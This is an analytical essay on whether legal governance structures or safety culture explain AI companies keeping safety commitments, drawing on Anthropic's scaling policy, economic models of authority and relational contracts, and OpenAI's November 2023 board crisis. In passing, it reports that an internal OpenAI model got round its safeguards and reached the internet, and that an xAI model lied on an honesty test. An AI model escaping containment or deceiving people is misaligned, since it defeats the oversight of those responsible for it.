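# Governance structures or safety culture: what explains whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

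## The two explanations and what each predicts

Companies that build advanced AI systems have publicly promised to test models before release and guard them against theft. A few have also promised to stop work if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of these promises were voluntary, and a company that keeps one can lose its lead over competitors. Only some of the promises have lasted, and observers disagree about why. One explanation is binding legal structures, such as control by a charity. The other is the norms of the staff and the convictions of the leaders.

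In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. As Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Suppose it reaches that point, and a rival with weaker safeguards keeps training and overtakes it. By pausing, Anthropic would lose its place at the front of the field and, by its own reasoning, its ability to do safety research. The dispute is over what would make it keep its promise in that situation.

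At first, Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, arguing that a company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. A board member quoted by Semafor compared the old approach to Odysseus tying himself to the mast so that he could not act on a later temptation. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, the company wrote that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others press on, "has not yet arisen". Because Anthropic has dropped the original promise, we cannot learn whether the company would have kept it.

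### The terms

A commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will develop, test, release or restrict its systems. It persists if its substance stays in force and the company keeps it even when doing so conflicts with its other goals. Delaying a launch to finish a safety report is therefore stronger evidence that a commitment persists than publishing a report when no launch is at stake.

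Governance structure means the legal rules on who may appoint, remove, overrule or sue the people running a company. Under nonprofit control, a charity's board appoints and removes the directors of a profit-making company. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI. According to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a special class of share would let the foundation keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake.

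A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both PBCs. A majority of Anthropic's board is also elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees do not profit from the company's growth.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, describes the different ways the leading companies arrived at their current structures. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and then turned its commercial side into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic, which grew out of an early split at OpenAI, has combined a PBC with a trust. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, grades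 companies on safety. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models.

The term safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). *Safety Culture* defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety, as an overriding priority, the attention it deserves, and adds that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically. It also calls safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", so the term includes the framework that managers build. Testing culture against structure requires a narrower sense: the shared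 norms and habits by which staff treat safety as a priority, regardless of the written rules.

Leadership belief is what a company's leaders think about the risks and about the worth of their promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He says that this promise depends only on conviction. Leaders' beliefs and staff culture are usually aligned, but they can diverge because a chief executive can change his mind in a week, while the habits of a whole staff take longer to change.

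### How each explanation could fail

On the structural account, promises last because somebody other than the managers can enforce them. Directors appointed by a charity or trust do not owe their seats to investors, and they can dismiss a chief executive who abandons a promise. If this account is right, promises should survive a change of leaders as long as the structure stands, and should weaken when the structure weakens, even if the same people remain in charge. It would be evidence against the account if promises lapsed under an intact structure, or continued much as before after the structure had gone. The account also assumes that the people with formal authority (the legal right to decide) have real authority (effective control over what the company does).

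The cultural account starts from the view that most decisions affecting safety never reach a board, such as how hard to push a test, whether an odd result is worth a delay, and whom to tell about it. Staff who care about the answers will do the work without being forced to, but staff who don't care can satisfy almost any written rule on paper. The account therefore predicts that a company's promise will survive a legal reorganisation if the people stay, and weaken if they leave, even if no legal document changes. The account is wrong if a company drops the promise while keeping its safety-minded staff and leaders, or if the promise holds after they leave.

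The cultural explanation predicts nothing if the only sign of a good culture is that the company kept its promises, because any outcome would then fit it. The IAEA's advisers saw a version of this problem in 1991. Attitudes are intangible, so an observer has to judge them by tangible signs, and the advisers expected every organisation to answer their recommendations with "But this is what we do already". Evidence about a company's culture therefore has to be separate from its record of keeping promises. It could include staff departures, or the people and computing power that the company assigns to safety work.

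The two accounts also overlap. When trustees pick directors who share their convictions, the structure works through the directors' beliefs, and founders who fear they will be tempted later may create a structure to restrain themselves. Leaders can also lobby to change the rules that bind them. A case can separate the two explanations if one factor changes while the other stays the same.

### Money, competition and outside law

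A rival explanation is that AI companies' need for capital, rather than their structure or culture, determines how they behave. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, published by Interconnects in 2024, argued that the leading companies were drifting towards ordinary corporate behaviour because the next generation of models would need about $100 billion, and investors provide that much only to companies that look normal to them. On this view, the companies' costs had risen but their culture had not changed. Lévesque compares the companies' legal forms and likewise concludes that all of them settle tensions between mission and money in favour of money.

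This explanation predicts that companies with different structures and cultures will give up the same promises at about the same time, when those promises become harder to keep. There is evidence for this in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), which reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. A purely structural account does not easily explain why an ordinary corporation and a company with a trust moved in the same direction. But the four cases are not independent. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried in March 2026 that others would use its revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

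Financial pressure can also come from within a governance structure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the charity's stake in the company at the end of 2025. The charity has legal control of OpenAI, but a stake that large also gives it a financial reason to want the company to grow. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no such reason.

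Law, by contrast, pushes companies to keep their commitments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice puts similar duties on its signatories. When a company keeps a promise because breaking it is illegal, an observer learns little about its trustees or staff. So far the legal pressure looks weak. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, and points out that these laws leave the content of the frameworks to the companies.

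### Broken, amended and untested promises

A company breaks a promise when the promise is still in force, the time comes to keep it, and the company doesn't. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. If the report was right, Google broke its promises, because it had not withdrawn them and the model's release was the time to keep them.

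A company amends a promise when it changes the terms openly and by its own procedure. The promise persists if its substance survives the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. There have been nine versions since 2023, and not every change has weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. But in July it narrowed the group guaranteed to see those reports unredacted, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

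The removal of the pause promise was an amendment too, and neither explanation easily accounts for it, because the trust was in place and Amodei was chief executive both before and after. A defender of structure can reply that the rules gave the trust only a consultative role on the policy, so they never protected this promise. A defender of culture can reply that the leaders had sincerely changed their minds about what a lone pause would achieve. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the explanations harder to refute unless defenders say beforehand which promises the structure covers and what the leaders believe.

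Other promises are never tested, and outsiders cannot tell these from promises that were kept. A company that promised to pause at a certain level of danger has no violation on record if it has never declared that level reached, and the company usually makes that declaration itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's RSP and led its 2026 revision, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the 2026 amendment removed some words but did little to change how the company was likely to act.

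### Why the evidence is hard to read

The sample is tiny, since only twelve companies have published frameworks like the RSP and only a handful of those compete at the frontier. Wider comparisons mostly measure something else. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI, then still under its older nonprofit arrangement, scored highest at 83.3%. However, the scores are based on what companies disclosed. Eleven of the 16 got zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but they may have had security measures they didn't disclose. The scores also don't show whether keeping a promise required a significant sacrifice.

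Structure and culture also occur together, because founders who worry about AI are the ones who seek unusual legal forms, and they then hire people who share their worry. Both explanations therefore predict Anthropic's top grade in the 2026 index equally well. Its trust may have contributed to the grade, or the founders' attitudes alone may account for it.

Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, calls the arrangement self-referential because the companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results. Even a numerical limit can leave room for dispute about when it applies. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports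 that a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models.

Motives are no easier to see. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and called the decision proactive. It could have come from trustees, staff, a worried chief executive or outside pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading that month. The shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so it is unclear how much the delay hurt the company, although *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.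 OpenAI, which has a different structure, had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times circumstances leave it little choice, in ways that are not obvious.

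Studying changes within a single company avoids some of these problems, because the founders and the history stay the same. OpenAI has been through two large changes. Its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, and the company restructured in October 2025 with Altman still in charge. Even these changes don't isolate the effect of structure, because many of the people had also changed by the time of the restructuring. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future, more capable systems, resigned in 2024 after disagreements with the leadership, and other senior people left as well.

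## Theory: legal power, actual power and promises that enforce themselves

With an economic model, researchers can vary a company's structure while holding its staff fixed, which they can rarely do when studying a real company's history. Two bodies of work are relevant, although neither was developed with AI companies in mind. One explains when the person with the legal right to decide actually decides, and the other explains when people keep promises that no court would enforce.

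### Why a board can hold every right and decide little

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models an organisation as an overseer and a manager. Its first example is a board of directors and a company's management. The organisation can pursue one of several projects, or none. At first the projects look alike, and some would turn out very badly, so nobody would pick one at random. Both people can study the projects, and the more effort they put in, the more likely they are to learn what each project would bring.

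The overseer learns this with probability E, and the manager with probability e. If the overseer knows, she picks her favourite project and gains a benefit B. If only the manager knows, he proposes his own favourite. The overseer could refuse, but a refusal leaves her with nothing, and she does not know which other project would be better. So she approves. In the simplest version, his proposal suits her with probability a and is otherwise worth nothing to her. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, the overseer's expected benefit is

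E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

The first term covers the decisions she really makes. The second covers the decisions he makes and she signs.

In an example with invented numbers, a part-time board meets a few times a year and learns enough to judge one proposal in ten, so E is 0.1, while the full-time managers have an e of 0.9. The board then decides 10% of the time and the managers decide 81% of the time, although the board could always legally overrule them. If a is 0.6, the board gets about 59% of what it would get if it knew everything. Tripling E to 0.3 would raise that to 68%, while raising a to 0.9 instead would raise it to 83%. A board like this gains more from choosing managers who want what it wants than from a large increase in scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole treat a as fixed, but they mention that recruitment, training and career paths, which are the usual tools for building a culture, could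 change it.

In the model, however, trusting its managers gives a board good reason to stop looking closely. The benefit of a little more scrutiny is proportional to 1 − e·a, which shrinks as a grows. In the example, this factor falls from 0.46 to 0.19 when a rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the managers' aims later change, a board that has stopped looking closely is badly placed to notice, and it can lose real authority even though its legal powers stay the same.

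Managers also gain real authority when their overseers are overloaded or in a hurry, because those overseers check less. Overseers are more hurried when a product has a short life, since delaying it to investigate costs more. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report. An AI company's board is in much the same position if it first hears of a model a week before launch.

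The overseer also depends on the manager for information. If their aims differ enough, the manager does better to withhold information that would help her investigate, because a well-informed overseer is more likely to overrule him. He may gain by sharing it if their aims are close. A board therefore gets the least information from managers whose aims conflict with its own, even though these are the managers it most needs to restrain.

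One remedy is to give the board its own source of information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Schuett's argument that AI developers need internal auditors to check that the developers keep their own safety commitments, because pausing development costs so much that they have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. In the model, auditors who report to the board raise E without requiring directors to work full time.

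The model also assumes that even a poor proposal is no worse for the overseer than doing nothing, which is why she approves everything when she is uninformed. This assumption is doubtful for AI safety, since an unsafe release could easily be worse than no release. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the projects would harm her. She can then refuse to approve anything until the manager shows her evidence that rules that project out, so her legal right is useful even when she knows nothing. This suggests that a board gains more from a rule that no model ships until the board has seen the test results than from a right to dismiss the chief executive afterwards, which is so disruptive that a sensible board would keep it for disasters. But the footnote also assumes that the overseer can check the evidence, and much of the evidence that an AI model is safe calls for judgment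 that directors may lack.

### Promises without a court

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment narrowly, as a course of action that an actor has made either impossible or harmful to itself to abandon. Governance structures mostly aim to make a company unable to break its promises. The loss of trust that would follow can make breaking a promise harmful to the company, even if the promise has no legal force.

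Economists call an informal promise of this kind a relational contract. *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990) uses the idea to explain culture within companies. No employment contract can cover every event, so employees have to let their employer decide what to do when something unforeseen comes up. They accept this if they trust the employer to be fair, and an employer that wants to keep their trust has a reason to be fair. But people may disagree about what fairness required in a situation that nobody foresaw. Kreps describes corporate culture as the set of principles that lets them agree, by showing them "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done".

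In Kreps's theory, the firm carries the reputation rather than any individual, as Itoh (2016) points out in *A Retrospective*. Each successive leader protects the firm's name because each has a stake in it. A promise could therefore outlast the people who made it, even without a trust or charity to guard it, provided that their successors also lose something if the name loses its value. A chief executive who plans to leave soon and has no such stake would have less reason to keep the firm's promises.

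Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, worked out when people keep promises that courts cannot enforce. Their example is a buyer who promises a supplier a bonus for good work. Both can see whether the work is good, but neither could prove it to a court. The buyer can take the goods and refuse to pay the bonus, but then the supplier will never rely on his word again. He pays as long as the supplier's future trust is worth more to him than the money he would save by refusing.

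A simplified version applies to an AI company's promise. Let G be what the company gains by breaking it, for instance by releasing a model before finishing the tests. Let L be what it then loses in every later period because staff, customers or governments no longer trust it. Let d be the weight that its leaders give to the next period compared with this one, so that a loss two periods away counts for d² of its size, and so on. The losses add up to L·d + L·d² + L·d³ and so on without end, which comes to L·d/(1 − d). The promise holds if

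G ≤ L·d/(1 − d)

With L = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9. The promise holds if the temptation is 5 but fails if it is 20. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

The result is very sensitive to d. If d drops to 0.8, the limit falls from 9 to 4, and the temptation of 5 exceeds it. Baker and colleagues allow for the chance that the relationship ends at a random date, and a higher chance of ending has the same effect as impatience. An AI company leader who believes that the next two years will settle who controls the technology therefore has little reason to protect a reputation whose benefits will come in ten years, even if he believes this because he takes the risks seriously.

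The loss, L, can also change. In the original model, it is the difference in value between the trusting relationship and the best alternative to it. An employee who is angry about a broken promise can punish the company by moving to a competitor that kept the same promise. If every competitor has dropped it, the employee has nowhere better to go, and the company loses less by breaking it. That would help explain the Future of Life Institute reviewers' finding that several companies with different structures weakened their promises to pause at around the same time.

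Baker and colleagues also observe that managers find a relational contract even harder to change than to keep, because the new understanding tends to look like a breach of the old. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 when it replaced its promise to pause. Companies will describe a change as an improvement whether their reasons are good or bad, and outsiders who cannot tell which companies have good reasons may stop trusting both kinds.

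### Adding a guardian

Suppose the company also has a guardian, such as a charity's board or a group of trustees, with the legal power to stop a breach. To succeed, the guardian has to learn of the breach, decide to act, and get the company to obey. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the guardian blocks a breach with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The temptation of 20 then has an expected value of about 7, which is under the limit of 9, so the company keeps its promise. If the chance of obedience is only 0.5, the expected value is 12.8 and the company breaks its promise, although the guardian's legal powers are the same.

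| Learns of the breach | Acts | Company obeys | Breach blocked | Expected gain | Promise (limit 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | – | – | 0 | 20 | Fails |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 7.0 | Holds |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 12.8 | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 10.0 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 11.0 | Fails |

A guardian cannot ensure that the promise is kept if it misses half the breaches or if the company obeys only half the time, even if every other step works perfectly. The chances are also linked in practice, because staff who would ignore a guardian's order are unlikely to have warned the guardian about the breach. A worse culture would therefore lower both the chance that the guardian learns of a breach and the chance that the company obeys.

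The example implicitly assumes that an attempted breach damages the company's reputation even if the guardian stops it. If a blocked attempt did no such damage, the leaders would compare a 35% chance of gaining 20 with a 35% chance of losing 9, and they would go ahead. The guardian would still stop about two attempts in three, but would deter none. Guardians who work in private and never disclose what they have blocked may therefore be giving up much of their influence.

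Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that the founders of any company should choose its formal structure partly for the informal promises it makes possible, because structure and promises affect each other. Looking back on twenty years of this work, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy again wrote that parties can choose a governance structure to support their relational contract.

### Amoral drift

The example simply assumes a number for obedience. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives a reason to expect that number to be low. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of publicly traded companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to profit by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide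 the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the polluting strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales propose remedies that take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar, Anthropic through its trust.

The chapter objects that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. A young company cannot afford to pay scarce engineers or suppliers of computing power entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in shares. These employees and suppliers become what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any investor does and whom the company cannot run without. A share sale in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so the value of employees' shares nearly tripled. Shares also make employees more willing to take risks, because they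 stand to gain enormously if a gamble succeeds, whereas an employee paid only a salary mainly wants the company to survive.

In the worked example, this weakens the commitment in two ways. Staff who lose money when the guardian intervenes are less likely to obey. They are also among the people who should punish a breach by withdrawing their trust, and they will be slow to do so when the breach makes them rich. If L falls from 1 to 0.7, the limit drops to 6.3, and the guardian whom the company obeys nine times in ten is no longer enough. Aghion and Tirole found that paying a manager for results increases his real authority, partly because he puts more work into his proposals. In their model the overseer can accept this because the pay rewards what she wants. A safety-minded board whose managers hold shares also loses control, but the shares don't align the managers' interests with the board's.

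The theory fits the staff revolt that helped to return Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023, but the chapter "can only speculate" about what drove those events. Employees might back a dismissed chief executive because they like him or think the board has made a mistake, and their shares would rise in value either way.

Resignations over safety by people with large stakes are also evidence against the strong claim that shares determine how staff behave. Jan Leike and the founders of Anthropic all left OpenAI, even though leaving generally means giving up future pay and any shares not yet earned. These cases are consistent with the weaker claim that shares push the staff as a whole towards profit, and may even support it. A resignation on principle harms the company once, but afterwards the company has one fewer person who would warn the board or refuse an order, and the remaining staff are on average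 more comfortable with its direction. Testing the weaker claim would require comparing how employees with large and small stakes acted in the same dispute, and this chapter has no such data.

The chapter's proposed remedies would be hard to carry out. A company could grant employees more shares after three years if it has met its safety goals. A board that had itself drifted from the mission might judge this leniently, so the chapter prefers an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. But some harms may appear only decades later, and few recruits would wait that long for their pay. Alternatively, a company could pay staff in cash, using loans that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, but it would be difficult to find enough investors willing to lend on those terms. The chapter concludes that the public should not leave the solution to private arrangements if it thinks AI poses serious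 threats.

### Why the culture is hard to build

If the structure works only when staff support it, a company might try to build that support directly. David Manheim, who has written about how AI companies could develop a safety culture, thinks they badly need one, and cites the carmakers that cheated on emissions tests as an example of what happens to rules without it. But he gives several reasons why developing one will be harder in AI than in aviation or nuclear power.

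A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the dangers, and AI researchers do not agree about them. People also take more care when a failure could hurt them personally, or when they face the danger every day. Most of the AI risks that worry Manheim are rare or lie in the future, and would largely affect other people. Pilots and reactor operators maintain their safety habits with checklists and drills for known hazards, but it is difficult to drill for something that has never happened. AI companies also took many of their norms from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Established habits are hard to change, and Manheim thinks companies are not recruiting people who would change them.

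He sees some promise in replacing routine drills with a regular search for future risks, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Audits would help most at companies that already care about safety. But even at a company that doesn't, a public audit could make its lack of safety common knowledge, which raises L in the model above.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, is more sceptical that a company can create a safety culture on demand. "Culture is not an operating system", it warns, and a company cannot install a culture and expect a predictable reduction in risk. Some organisations have run hazardous technology safely for long periods because their staff actively managed its known weaknesses. Whether such practices change anything depends on the authority, incentives and decision-making structures around them.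 An engineer with excellent habits may still have no power to delay a launch. Without some authority behind it, a culture may achieve as little as the guardian in the worked example would if nobody obeyed.

### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

A company might also behave recklessly even if everyone who works there is conscientious. A company is worth nothing if it goes bankrupt or if its product destroys the world. If it followed only its financial interest, it would treat these outcomes as equally bad, and would accept some risk of catastrophe to reduce its risk of bankruptcy. Its employees would recognize that catastrophe is worse, but they may be unable to act on that.

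Suppose a hundred engineers would all prefer to delay a dangerous release. They could stop it if they all refused to work on it, but none of them knows how many others would join in, and one who refuses alone may be replaced while the release goes ahead. The company might also separate those who understand the danger from everyone else, or hire people who rarely speak up. These practices can arise without anyone planning them, because companies whose habits happen to keep work going will tend to outgrow the rest.

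Companies sometimes interfere with employees' attempts to organise. McCombs School of Business' *How Companies Quietly Undercut Dissent* describes how, when workers at a Virginia warehouse began to form a union in 2016, Amazon tracked where they gathered and put anti-union messages in the toilets. The US labour regulator later made the company admit in writing that it had illegally watched and threatened workers, but by then the union drive had failed. The dispute was about labour rights at a warehouse, where people are much easier to replace than at an AI laboratory.

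Replacing a leading AI researcher takes time and usually means settling for someone less able, so a refusal hurts the company even when only a few people join it. If staff are valuable enough to defeat a board, as the Harvard Law Review argues, they are also valuable enough to defend a promise against their own chief executive if they want to.

A more ordinary explanation is that most employees treat their work as just a job. They have no settled view about where AI is heading, and their leaders could not easily give them one. A company that grows very fast also hires whole groups of people who bring habits from their previous employers, so its culture can fragment without anyone suppressing dissent. On this explanation, worried employees mostly leave because they feel ignored, and others like them never apply. Critics reply that this still filters out the people who care most about safety,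 whatever the intention. They have a point, but their argument becomes impossible to refute if they treat a lack of evidence of suppression as a sign of subtler suppression.

Some employees may also support a risky decision in good conscience because they accept the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. They could be right, but people at several competing companies reason this way, and they cannot all work for the most careful one.

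This makes it harder to infer what a company will do from what its employees privately think, though it doesn't show how often responsible people produce irresponsible decisions. The cultural account requires employees to know that their colleagues share their concern and will act on it, which is a much stronger condition than each of them being worried.

### The missing measurements

The models identify the quantities that matter but don't give their values, and the answer to the whole question depends on those values. Nobody outside an AI company knows how much a month's delay would harm it, how much trust it would lose by breaking a promise, or how heavily its leaders discount the future. In the worked example, with everything else unchanged, the promise fails when the chance of obedience is 0.75 and holds when it is 0.77. No available method could detect that difference between two companies.

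Aghion and Tirole discuss measuring real authority by asking people in questionnaires, seeing whom decisions benefit, or counting how often an overseer overrules a manager. The count alone is misleading because a manager who expects a refusal will not make the proposal. A board that has never blocked a release might be powerless, or it might have enough power that managers don't propose releases they expect it to block.

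Companies' own documents are a poor guide to their safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the risk culture described in companies' published safety policies. For leadership's commitment to managing risk, xAI got 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. In its policy, xAI says it "seriously considers safety and security", while Google DeepMind's policy has little on the subject. The scores measure only what each company wrote, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in 2026.

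Obedience is the hardest thing to estimate in advance, because nobody knows whether staff will accept an unwelcome decision from a guardian until the guardian makes one, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023.

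## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, under rules that let it do so without anyone else's approval. By the following Wednesday, although the rules had not changed, he was back in his job and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were off the board.

### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its 2018 Charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being a legal duty to act in somebody else's interest. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values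 that came close to building AGI first, which would be very expensive. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and wanted to offer its staff start-up-style shares. It therefore created a profit-making subsidiary in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

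The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* adds that a later rule change would raise the profit cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered to Microsoft, the largest investor, because its licence covered only technology developed before that point. Confino's (2023) *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. But Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed, and could threaten to withhold it.

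Altman presented the board's power as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023 (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

The bylaws made this easy, because a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six. Two of the six were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four now made up a majority, which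 would have required five votes on a board of nine.

### From 17 to 22 November

Sutskever prepared the case against Altman. He testified under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until enough directors had left that the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for supporting evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

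On 17 November the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. In the announcement published by OpenAI (2023), they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard the news about a minute before the public did.

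Executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. During the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised. OpenAI had itself said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race.

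By Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices negotiating their return, with Nadella as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them both, but the board replaced her as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. He held the post for two days, and *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence that Altman had done something wrong.

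Microsoft then announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and Nadella said anyone else who left OpenAI would be welcome too. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Confino counted more than 700 signatures from about 750 employees that day, and the number eventually reached 745 out of 770, or 97%. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

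The two sides reached a deal on the night of 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither regained his seat on the board. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers.

### What the directors were worried about

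Some early press reports suggested that the board dismissed Altman over safety. The New York Times reported that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly, and other reports linked the dismissal to a research project called Q*. If safety was not involved, the episode provides little evidence about either governance structure or safety culture, since no safety commitment was at stake.

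The best evidence for that view came in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review also found the old board had acted in good faith. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

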